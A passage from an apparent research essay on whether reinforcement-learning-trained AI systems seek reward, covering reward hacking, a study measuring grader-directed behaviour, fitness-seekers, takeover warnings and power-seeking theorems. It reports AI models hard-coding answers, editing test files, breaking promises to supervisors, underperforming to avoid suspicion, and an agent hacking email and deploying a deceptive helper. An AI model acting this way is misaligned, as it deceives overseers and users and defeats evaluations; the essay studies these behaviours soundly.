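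The title *Utility ≠ Reward* caused a separate confusion. Mikulik used "reward" for what training optimises and "utility", as a metaphor, for what the trained system pursues. Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the essay, had been using the same words to contrast agents that have their own representation of a goal with agents that pursue a reward signal, a distinction Dewey had drawn in 2011. Dai made a table to show that the two distinctions are independent. It appears here in slightly expanded wording.

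| | Pursues a goal it represents | Pursues a reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues what its designer or training process optimised for | A hypothetical machine built to make paperclips | A "dumb" agent trained by reinforcement learning |
| Pursues a learned objective that differs from it | A person who has thought their values through | A rat |

Evolution selected rats for reproducing, but in Dai's table they pursue rewards in their own brains. Rats therefore pursue something other than what evolution optimised for, as Mikulik's slogan "utility ≠ reward" implies, yet they are reward maximisers in Dai's sense. A language model could similarly fail to learn what its developers rewarded and instead pursue high scores from any grader it meets. So the slogan, as Mikulik meant it, doesn't rule out a system that seeks reward.

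Economists and reinforcement learning researchers could also read the slogan as restating the earlier point that utility corresponds to return, not to a single reward. That reading has no bearing on what a trained system pursues. Mikulik told Dai that the words were meant to be friendly and familiar, and offered to add a footnote.

### Would a different name help?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers fooled themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "understand" is assuming what they still have to show. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood anything. He also suggested using names that describe what the code does, such as "node-net-intersection-finder".

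Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* argues that "reward" is about the worst possible name for the signal if we want to ask neutrally whether a system will care about it, since rewarding things are desirable by definition. Turner guesses that control theorists in the 1950s reasonably spoke of minimising cost, reinforcement learning researchers turned this into maximising reward, and Bostrom repeated the phrase. In a 2022 essay, Turner proposed "cognition-updater" instead. Turner also warns elsewhere about "discount rate", because the discount factor belongs to the training algorithm, and a policy trained with a low one need not be impatient.

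Calling reward a "cognition-updater" removes the bad argument that a system trained with reward must want reward. Nobody would infer from "we trained it with a cognition-updater" that the system must want cognition updates. The name "utility function" can mislead people in a similar way, by suggesting that the function must measure wellbeing.

But "cognition-updater" isn't neutral either. It makes the button seem like something no sensible system would want, which lends some unearned support to the opposite conclusion. It also leaves out which behaviour the updates favour. To predict that the trash robot will hide trash behind the sofa, we need to know that it earns reward for a clean-looking room, not just that a signal updates its cognition. The name is also inaccurate, because the gradient determines the direction of the update and reward only scales it.

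The mechanism is hard to describe in a word. Turner first called reward the "antecedent-computation-reinforcer", meaning that it strengthens whatever computations came before it, but corrected the essay in November 2022 because this isn't true in general. In the table near the start of this section, for example, a run with a return of 8 makes its own action less likely after we subtract 10 from the return.

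Describing training by its mechanism can also lead people to underestimate what it can do. One commenter, who had taught the subject, said researchers had long known that policy gradients give more weight to runs with high reward, and that the confusion had other causes. For instance, the most impressive systems of the 2010s did choose actions by maximising a learned estimate. The same commenter warned that someone who thinks of training only as reweighting may conclude that it can never produce an intelligent system with aims, just as some people concluded that a program trained to predict the next word could only be a parrot.

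New technical terms have had mixed success. The 2019 report used "mesa-optimiser" because "inner optimiser" had led readers to imagine several small optimisers inside one network. Some readers then thought the new term meant one very specific failure, and Mikulik later said that "learned goal-directedness" might have been a better term, though a cumbersome one.

When an author writes that a model acts "to get reward", Ringer suggests trying to restate the argument in terms of selection, and then without the word "reward". This requires no new vocabulary. The two versions of the deception argument given earlier pass this test. The argument "It will seize the button because it maximises reward" doesn't pass until someone adds a reason to think that training produced a system with that aim.

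Restating everything in this way takes time, though. A reader of Turner's 2025 follow-up admitted to constantly saying that training makes AIs want to get reward, while meaning only that they do things an untampered reward function would score highly. The reader knew of no other phrase as short and natural, and doubted that the difference mattered, since a released system usually has no reward signal to seize. Another reader answered that being confident a system was a true reward optimiser would matter a great deal, because developers could then worry less about whether it had learned some unintended goal, and would need to put more effort into protecting the reward function. The signal might also remain after release if future systems keep learning while they work.

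## Does reward hacking show that language models want reward?

Language models that write code sometimes pass tests by hard-coding the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Developers call this reward hacking. It is common enough that people ask Turner whether it refutes the 2022 essay, which predicted that reinforcement learning wouldn't produce systems that mainly pursue reward. In the 2025 follow-up, Turner admits drafting a post that partly conceded the point before remembering that the essay was about something else. The mistake is easy to make because people use "reward hacking" for more than one behaviour and often read a motive into it.

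### Gaming, tampering and seeking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "reward hacking" for any easy solution that formally maximises an objective but perverts the designer's intent. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no messes, and might cover a mess with something it can't see through. This is specification gaming, since the robot leaves the scoring mechanism alone. The paper also includes a board-game program that interferes with the sensor that counts its score, which is reward tampering. Some cases fall in between, such as the robot closing its eyes, because the scoring program still works but no longer gets the information it needs.

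A single label makes sense from the trainer's side, because in all these cases reward goes up while the work gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. If $J$ is expected return, a proxy reward is hackable when some change from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ gives

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

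They prove that this is nearly always possible. If we allow every policy, including randomised ones, the only exceptions are when the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. The definition compares returns and doesn't refer to what a policy is trying to do.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that developers can address gaming by specifying rewards better, whereas tampering calls for a design in which the agent can't control its reward signal.

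*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of a safety test or a monitor of a released system. Because reward-seeking concerns the reason for a model's behaviour, a reward-seeking model can still behave well, and cheating alone doesn't show that a model is considering a grader.

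| Behaviour | Without reward-seeking | With reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | Solves the problem because the user asked | Solves the problem because it expects a grader to check |
| Specification gaming | Skips difficult tests out of habit | Works out what the tests check and hard-codes those answers |
| Reward tampering | Edits the test file because training reinforced that habit | Edits the test file to raise its score |

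OpenAI's 2016 post about the boat that circled for points described the agent as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals". Højmark and colleagues cite the same boat as an example of gaming without reward-seeking, because it could learn to circle without any idea that something was grading it.

### What Turner claimed and predicted

Turner argues that the reward hacking people have seen in language models is almost entirely specification gaming. It therefore doesn't contradict the 2022 claim, which was about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

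A model devoted to the user's task would have no reason to hard-code answers, so when we see a model do it, we can be fairly sure that training produced something else, such as a collection of bad habits or a tendency to seek reward. Hard-coding alone doesn't show which, because either could lead a model to hard-code answers when it can get away with it.

A model's written reasoning may seem to settle the matter. Suppose it writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" and then does X. Turner lists four things this could mean:

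- The model uses "reward" loosely for doing well.
- It has read that AIs reason about reward and is repeating the pattern.
- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
- It wants reward for itself.

Only the last of these contradicts the 2022 claim.

Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study, as evidence. The researchers trained a Claude model on tasks where it could earn reward through increasingly serious misbehaviour, beginning with flattery, and then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in only a tiny fraction of tens of thousands of trials. Højmark and colleagues cite the same study when they warn that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process. The result is compatible with both views, because tampering was very rare but did occur. The low rate doesn't show that the model was indifferent to reward, since it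 may not have considered tampering, or other training may have discouraged it. Models have also become far more capable since then.

Turner has also set out what result would refute the prediction that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. Someone would have to publish evidence of a trained system that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
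2. It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or by deceiving the process that assigns it.

A second prediction concerns whether the system is only imitating stories about AI. To refute it, researchers would also have to find the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, show that the behaviour persists when stereotypes about misbehaving AIs are removed, or credibly trace it to reinforcement learning alone.

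These conditions are demanding. A model that always gave graders what they wanted, at the user's expense, might not meet them if it never interfered with the reward signal. The third condition is also hard to apply, because a model that disguises hard-coded answers as a real solution is gaming the tests but arguably also deceiving the process that assigns reward.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

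Turner wrote in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to test why an AI took an action. The following year, Højmark and colleagues tried to address this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader. A model that wants to please its grader should change its behaviour when it learns that the grader has different preferences, even if the user wants the opposite.

The researchers could have described the grader's tastes in the prompt, but capable models often recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected the real graders to reward that choice. Instead, they fine-tuned each model on about 9,200 synthetic documents, such as news articles, training manuals and academic papers, written as though the new beliefs were true. In one, a script for a tutorial video, programs that use list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) have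 a 96% pass rate on code-quality checks. The documents describe what graders and others prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

Teaching the model only that the grader rewards list comprehensions isn't enough to show why it begins to use more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early tests. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law and switched to comprehensions. In the final design, the documents therefore describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, such as a grader that prefers comprehensions and users who prefer ordinary loops.

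One copy of the model isn't enough either, since it may have liked comprehensions all along. A second copy learns the reverse, that the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions. Let $f$ be the use of comprehensions, $\neg f$ the use of loops, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party. If $R$ is the share of programs with comprehensions, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

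Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs. If the second copy uses them in 75%, the gap is 5 percentage points, and the model mostly follows its own habits. If the second copy uses them in 20%, the gap is 60 points, and the grader's supposed taste strongly affects how the model writes code. A negative gap would mean that the model follows users' preferences instead of the grader's.

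A rate that starts near 0 or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers usually compare log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, instead of rates. They ran the fine-tuning once for each condition. When they repeated one condition five times with an earlier version of the method, the rates stayed within about 6 percentage points of each other, though the repeats shared most of their documents.

### The gap grew during training

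OpenAI supplied four checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from early to late in a reinforcement learning run for its reasoning model o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the results aren't direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three matters of coding style, both directions of belief, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law.

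On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints favored the grader over every other party more strongly than the early one did, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints simply recalled the documents better and so acted more fully on a preference they already had, and found none that accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on short programming problems, but smaller and less consistent on longer exercises and on tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma.

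Few people care whether a program uses loops, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each then received a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, each copy had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

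| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | about 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader wanted completion changed little. But learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the deception, even though the leadership supposedly now wanted the task done. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which a model has to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, showed a similar pattern.

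Some of the late checkpoint's reasoning was explicit. In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests and fail an unfinished task, so it made the promise and broke it.

The model became honest when it thought the grader valued honesty, but honesty that depends on a grader is only as reliable as the grader. A model that is honest for this reason may stop being honest when it thinks the grader can't detect dishonesty or isn't checking.

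### Do reward hackers seek reward?

Højmark and colleagues also checked whether their method measures what they intended. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, it failed for the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think that the original model already did so and that this version had learned its new role least thoroughly.

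The most direct evidence on reward hacking comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained independently. Both learned to pass programming tasks by editing the unit test files. Because the tests determined the reward, this is tampering rather than gaming, though people call such models reward hackers. The table shows the average percentage-point gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions against loops.

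| Model | Original | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss-120b hacker seems to have learned something broader than how to edit tests. But Kimi K2.5 learned the same hack and remained much less sensitive to beliefs about the grader, so we can't tell how strongly a model seeks reward just from the fact that it hacks. The comparison is imperfect because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have been less relevant to Kimi K2.5, a model from another company. Redwood also had the independent impression that Kimi K2.5 absorbed the training less deeply.

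### What the gap leaves open

On one of Turner's four readings of "to get higher reward", the late o3 checkpoint used "reward" only as a loose word for doing well. But then it would be odd for its choices to depend so heavily on what the grader preferred when the leadership wanted the opposite. Imitation, another of the readings, is harder to exclude, because a model that had absorbed the stereotype of a reward-seeking AI would follow the grader too.

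The gap also can't distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition isn't meant to. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and keep some other goal. As long as the grader has power over the model, both motives lead to the same choices. If the grader lost that power, the choices would differ, because a model that only wanted to avoid modification would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader.

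The results don't refute Turner's predictions either. In the promise test, the model finishes the task because it believes the grader rewards finishing, so it doesn't have to choose between the task and reward. Another test offers that choice by having a user ask for an odd number while stray text in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even numbers. In one transcript, a late checkpoint answered 4 but didn't try to influence the signal. Across the tests in which the researchers described the grader in the prompt, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, well below Turner's 70%.

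The study has other limits. The evidence that the gap grows comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. If the method found no gap in a new model, the model might not seek reward, or it might not have believed the documents. More capable models may also notice that someone has planted beliefs in them.

### Models that know they are being graded

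Other evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Højmark and colleagues summarise several from 2026. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training runs, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

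Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's network represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed the network's behaviour and lowered its reward. But the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post about their study, Højmark and colleagues say that these findings concern grader awareness and do not directly measure reward-seeking. The distinction is reasonable, since a student can know that an exam counts and still answer out of interest in the subject. The suppression experiment is the more informative of the two because it shows that awareness affected the model's behavior.

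The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is hard to explain as a simple desire for a high score, since a model that wanted only the highest score on that task would have submitted the perfect answers, unless it expected to lose reward if someone noticed. The model's reasoning suggests that it cared at least partly about not getting caught.

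### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that discussions of reward-seeking are too narrow, because several simple motives would lead a model to do well in training. It describes three idealised types:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current run.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for the single action it is taking.
- An influence-seeker wants developers to keep and use it, so that it shapes how released systems behave, and will give up reward for this.

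When the only reward comes at the end of a run, every action has the same return, so a reward-on-the-episode seeker and a return-on-the-action seeker behave alike. They can differ when rewards arrive at several steps. Suppose that at the last step an agent can give up 1 point of reward to alter the record of an earlier step and add 10 points there. The total reward for the run would rise by 9, but the return for the last action would fall by 1, because return counts only rewards from that step on. Only the reward-on-the-episode seeker would alter the record. Redwood Research thinks a return-on-the-action seeker might be less likely to take over, since it could hardly do so in a single action, but doesn't find this very reassuring because the system's actions might still work together.

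Developers could look for reward-seekers with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated environment, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward in the current run should accept, even if it knows its developers will then refuse to release it. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting would hurt its chance of release. The test is useful only if the model believes the offer, and the model may well suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against what it did.

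A developer who catches a reward-seeker will be tempted to keep training until the signs disappear. This might produce a model with better motives, or it might produce one that disbelieves honest tests, or an influence-seeker that is much harder to detect. Højmark and colleagues similarly worry that training may only teach a reward-seeker which behaviour earns reward in which setting, because a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly earns as much reward as a model that does what its developers intend. Their grader gap couldn't easily separate Redwood's three types, because in ordinary tests all three have reason to do what the grader rewards.

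Redwood Research says fitness-seekers may not arise, since a patchwork of separate habits could earn just as much reward. It doesn't count fixed habits, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, as fitness-seeking, and it expects models with only such habits to be less dangerous because they are less ambitious. Its later piece, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

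### Does Christiano's takeover warning depend on models wanting reward?

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field's Forbes Australia article *'Sock puppets'* (2026) connects this danger with reward. According to the article, training gives AI systems an incentive to get a high score instead of teaching them to help people, and they are learning to game the grading. A reader could easily conclude that the warning assumes models want reward.

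Christiano defines a takeover more broadly. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition as a situation in which "there are AI systems pursuing goals" and those systems are in charge, so that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't depend on what the goals are. It would cover a system that seized control to protect its reward signal, as in the argument by Cohen and colleagues, but also an influence-seeker or a system that pursued an assigned task too single-mindedly.

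The example in Field's headline fits the last description best. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email. Field presents this as gaming the grading process, but there is no grader in the account. An agent that cared only about completing the challenge would have had the same reason to deceive people. The incident is good evidence that models can pursue a goal by harmful means, but it does little to show that the goal is reward.

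Another of Christiano's remarks comes closer to describing reward-seeking. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. Whatever the systems ultimately want, this matters for the warning because developers learn less from safety tests if models behave differently during them.

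The argument about training doesn't depend on agents wanting reward either. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that receive reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still yields more reward on average, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. Like the trash robot with one bad habit, an agent could learn to treat rules this way without wanting reward.

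According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Most of the warning would therefore still hold even if it were proved that no model wants reward for its own sake. To rebut it, a critic would have to argue that very capable systems won't pursue goals that conflict with people's, or that people could still stop them if they did.

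## Do theorems about reward-maximising policies show that trained systems seek power?

Christiano's definition of a takeover doesn't specify what the AI systems want, so we need some reason to think that systems with different goals would all seek control. The usual reason, which Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, is that money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Sceptics reply that people who expect machines to crave power are attributing human instincts to them.

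Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. The final version of their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), proves that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down. Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that trained systems need not pursue reward, and he now considers the theorem irrelevant to them.

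### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function $R$ that assigns a reward to every state, and write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the value of state $s$ under the best policy for $R$. The power of a state is an average over some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

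Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3, and one that can choose from three gets 3/4. These are averages over many reward functions, each with its own optimal policy, so power measures how well all those policies would do from the same state, not how well any single agent does.

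Power also depends on the distribution over reward functions. If we were certain that the reward function gave 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore used a symmetry argument to get a result that didn't depend on choosing a convenient distribution.

### Counting the ways to assign rewards

Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and then go to either the garden or the kitchen. There are six ways to assign payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 to the three outcomes.

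| Shutdown | Garden | Kitchen | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Shut down |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Shut down |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Stay on |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Stay on |

Staying on is optimal in four of the six rows. Swapping the payoffs of shutdown and the garden in the first row gives the third row, and swapping those of shutdown and the kitchen gives the fourth. The same swaps turn the second row into the last two. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has two counterparts that favour staying on, for any three different payoffs.

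Turner and colleagues call the set of shuffled versions of a reward function its orbit. Roughly, they prove that if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then the first action is optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as the second. Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise long-run average reward. Such an agent does best by settling in the best state it can reach, and shutdown is usually only one of many reachable states. For an agent with a discount factor of 0, only the reward of the next state counts, so any further options make no difference.

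The optimal action doesn't always lead to more power, so the theorem isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3. Similarly, going to the airport gives a traveller more possible destinations but is a detour for anyone who only wants to reach the next town.

The table counts reward functions, each with its optimal policy, not the networks that training might produce. If a designer chooses the payoffs in the first row, the optimal policy shuts down, and the other five rows have no effect on it. The probability of staying on would be four in six only if a row were picked at random.

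### From "most reward functions" to trained systems

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" warns that learned policies are rarely optimal and that its results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. It adds that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some reward functions in an orbit may be more likely than others. It also says there is no formal understanding yet of whether policies that seek power in its sense tend to disempower anyone else. But it describes its key conclusions as likely to generalise, and it conjectures that optimal policies for agents that discount the future very little tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

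Turner went further in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, drawing on the paper to say that very few objectives would avoid catastrophe if an AI maximised them, and that it is probably hard to find one that would. The theorem doesn't support this, because it shows only that most shuffled reward functions favour keeping options open, which may be harmless. It also doesn't measure how hard it is for a designer to choose one of the others.

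Turner and Tadepalli make the step to trained systems explicit in a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They say their results suggest that, once reinforcement learning is capable enough, "trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world". In a footnote, they admit to using the term "reward function" "somewhat loosely" when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals.

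In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says he "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving theorems about power-seeking because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. He calls both papers "irrelevant counting arguments".

The essay explains what is wrong with such arguments by quoting Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. A function can match every training example and still give any answer to the remaining problems. There are about 20,000 possible sums, so a function picked at random from those that fit the training data would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. By this count, the network should almost certainly fail on new problems, yet real networks learn to add. Training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the data, so we can't predict what it will find by counting them.

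Belrose and Pope were criticising a different conclusion, that training will probably produce AIs that secretly scheme against people. But their objection applies to any argument that infers "a trained network will probably do this" from "most functions do this". It removes a reason to expect power-seeking, but gives no reason to think that trained networks won't seek power. Turner says in his essay that a better argument would have to estimate how much of the space of network parameters leads to each behaviour, which nobody can yet do well.

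### Do the theorems need optimal policies?

Turner and Tadepalli's main result is that the counting argument doesn't require an optimal agent. They consider any procedure that takes some setting $\theta$, such as a reward function, and produces a choice between two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever a setting makes it choose $A$, shuffling that setting can make it choose $B$. If there are $n$ such shuffles and they all lead to different settings, then in every orbit

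$$\#\{\theta \text{ that favour } B\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta \text{ that favour } A\}$$

In the table, $A$ is shutdown, $B$ contains the garden and the kitchen, and $n$ is 2. An agent that always chose the *worst* outcome would also stay on in four of the six cases, because the garden or the kitchen has the lowest payoff in four of them. The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that shut down whatever the payoffs, because that agent would not be retargetable.

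The procedure can also be a training algorithm, whose setting is the reward function and whose choice is the trained policy's behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, couldn't learn to leave the first room whatever the rewards for keys and swords, so nobody could retarget it to the other rooms. A better algorithm can explore those rooms, so swapping the rewards for a key and a sword can make the trained agent leave the first room to get the sword. They expect that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They think the reason present agents don't resist shutdown is that they can't learn such complicated plans, not that such plans would earn less reward.

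This is an improvement, because the theorem can now cover whatever policy training produces, optimal or not. But someone has to show that the training method is retargetable in the relevant way. For advanced systems, Turner and Tadepalli offer only what they call speculation that different rewards would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. The theorem is also still about most possible settings. Developers don't choose rewards at random, so the settings they use may not favour power-seeking even if most do.

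### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) say in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that the earlier theorems don't immediately imply that a trained agent will seek power, because the agent may not learn to optimise the training reward and training shapes its goals to reflect people's preferences. They therefore consider only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In CoinRun, for instance, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit.

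Suppose the trained agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or stay on, and none of the states it can reach appeared in training. We can shuffle the rewards of those states without changing which training behaviour is best, so all the shuffled goals still fit the training behaviour. If a goal favours shutdown, we can turn it into one that favours staying on by swapping shutdown's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. With nine such states, at least nine times as many fitting goals favour staying on as shutting down.

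Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function of its own, that it has a high discount factor, and that rewards are never negative. The last assumption matters because the agent in their model collects the shutdown reward once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. If every state it could reach gave a negative reward, shutting down immediately might be best.

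Krakovna and Kramar's most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from those that fit the training data. The addition example is a counterexample to this reasoning, since the count there also includes only functions that fit. An agent that learned to obey stop commands in training might well obey them in a new building, although most of the goals on their list would lead it to refuse. Their paper is more convincing on a weaker claim, that good behaviour in training doesn't settle what a system will do elsewhere, as the agents that ran past the coin also show.

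### What counts as one outcome?

David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that the phrase "instrumental convergence" tends to combine: power may help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may pursue power, and it may pursue so much that people permanently lose control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent can have power in the 2021 theorem's sense and still want to benefit humanity or save the whales.

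Thorstad also objects that the result depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has five states, the earlier example now has seven possible final outcomes. The highest payoff falls in Dreamland in 5/7 of the assignments, whereas it fell on shutdown in only 1/3. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would now choose Dreamland.

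A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see hardly any difference between one sheep-counting state and another, so we shouldn't shuffle their rewards independently. This seems right, but it means we need to know what agents care about before we can learn anything from the count. An agent that cares about factories or patients can do more for them while it is running, however many states we use to describe shutdown. That is the original informal argument, and it doesn't depend on counting states.

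Thorstad also questions whether an agent with good values was lucky to get them. Suppose someone assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would make this person a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more ways to rearrange the values and get a criminal. But these extra possibilities don't make a decent person more likely to commit a crime.

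Thorstad is less persuasive about language models. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an unacceptable plan, but not that it would avoid one while working on a task. In the promise experiment described earlier, the o3 checkpoint broke its promise even though it had recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure.

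*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Turner's early papers and Thorstad. It accepts some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that this often doesn't help predict behaviour, because we can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, one job might bring more money and another more influence. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that controlled nearly everything could do almost anything the alternatives would allow.

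### A newer theorem with the same gap

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy reward for outcomes, without assuming that rewards are shuffled at random. Under their conditions, the proxy would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences to be safe. In their example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and few of those arrangements would suit people. The danger comes from the agent's competence, so limiting its capabilities by the right amount can make it both safe and useful.

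The paper states that its results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". But an objective is different from the system trained on it. The agent in the paper's model knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy exactly. A company could produce a dangerous objective and then train a network that doesn't maximise it, for the same reasons that applied to policy gradients. The theorem is a good reason not to build an extremely capable maximiser of a fixed proxy, but we need other evidence to tell whether ordinary training produces one.

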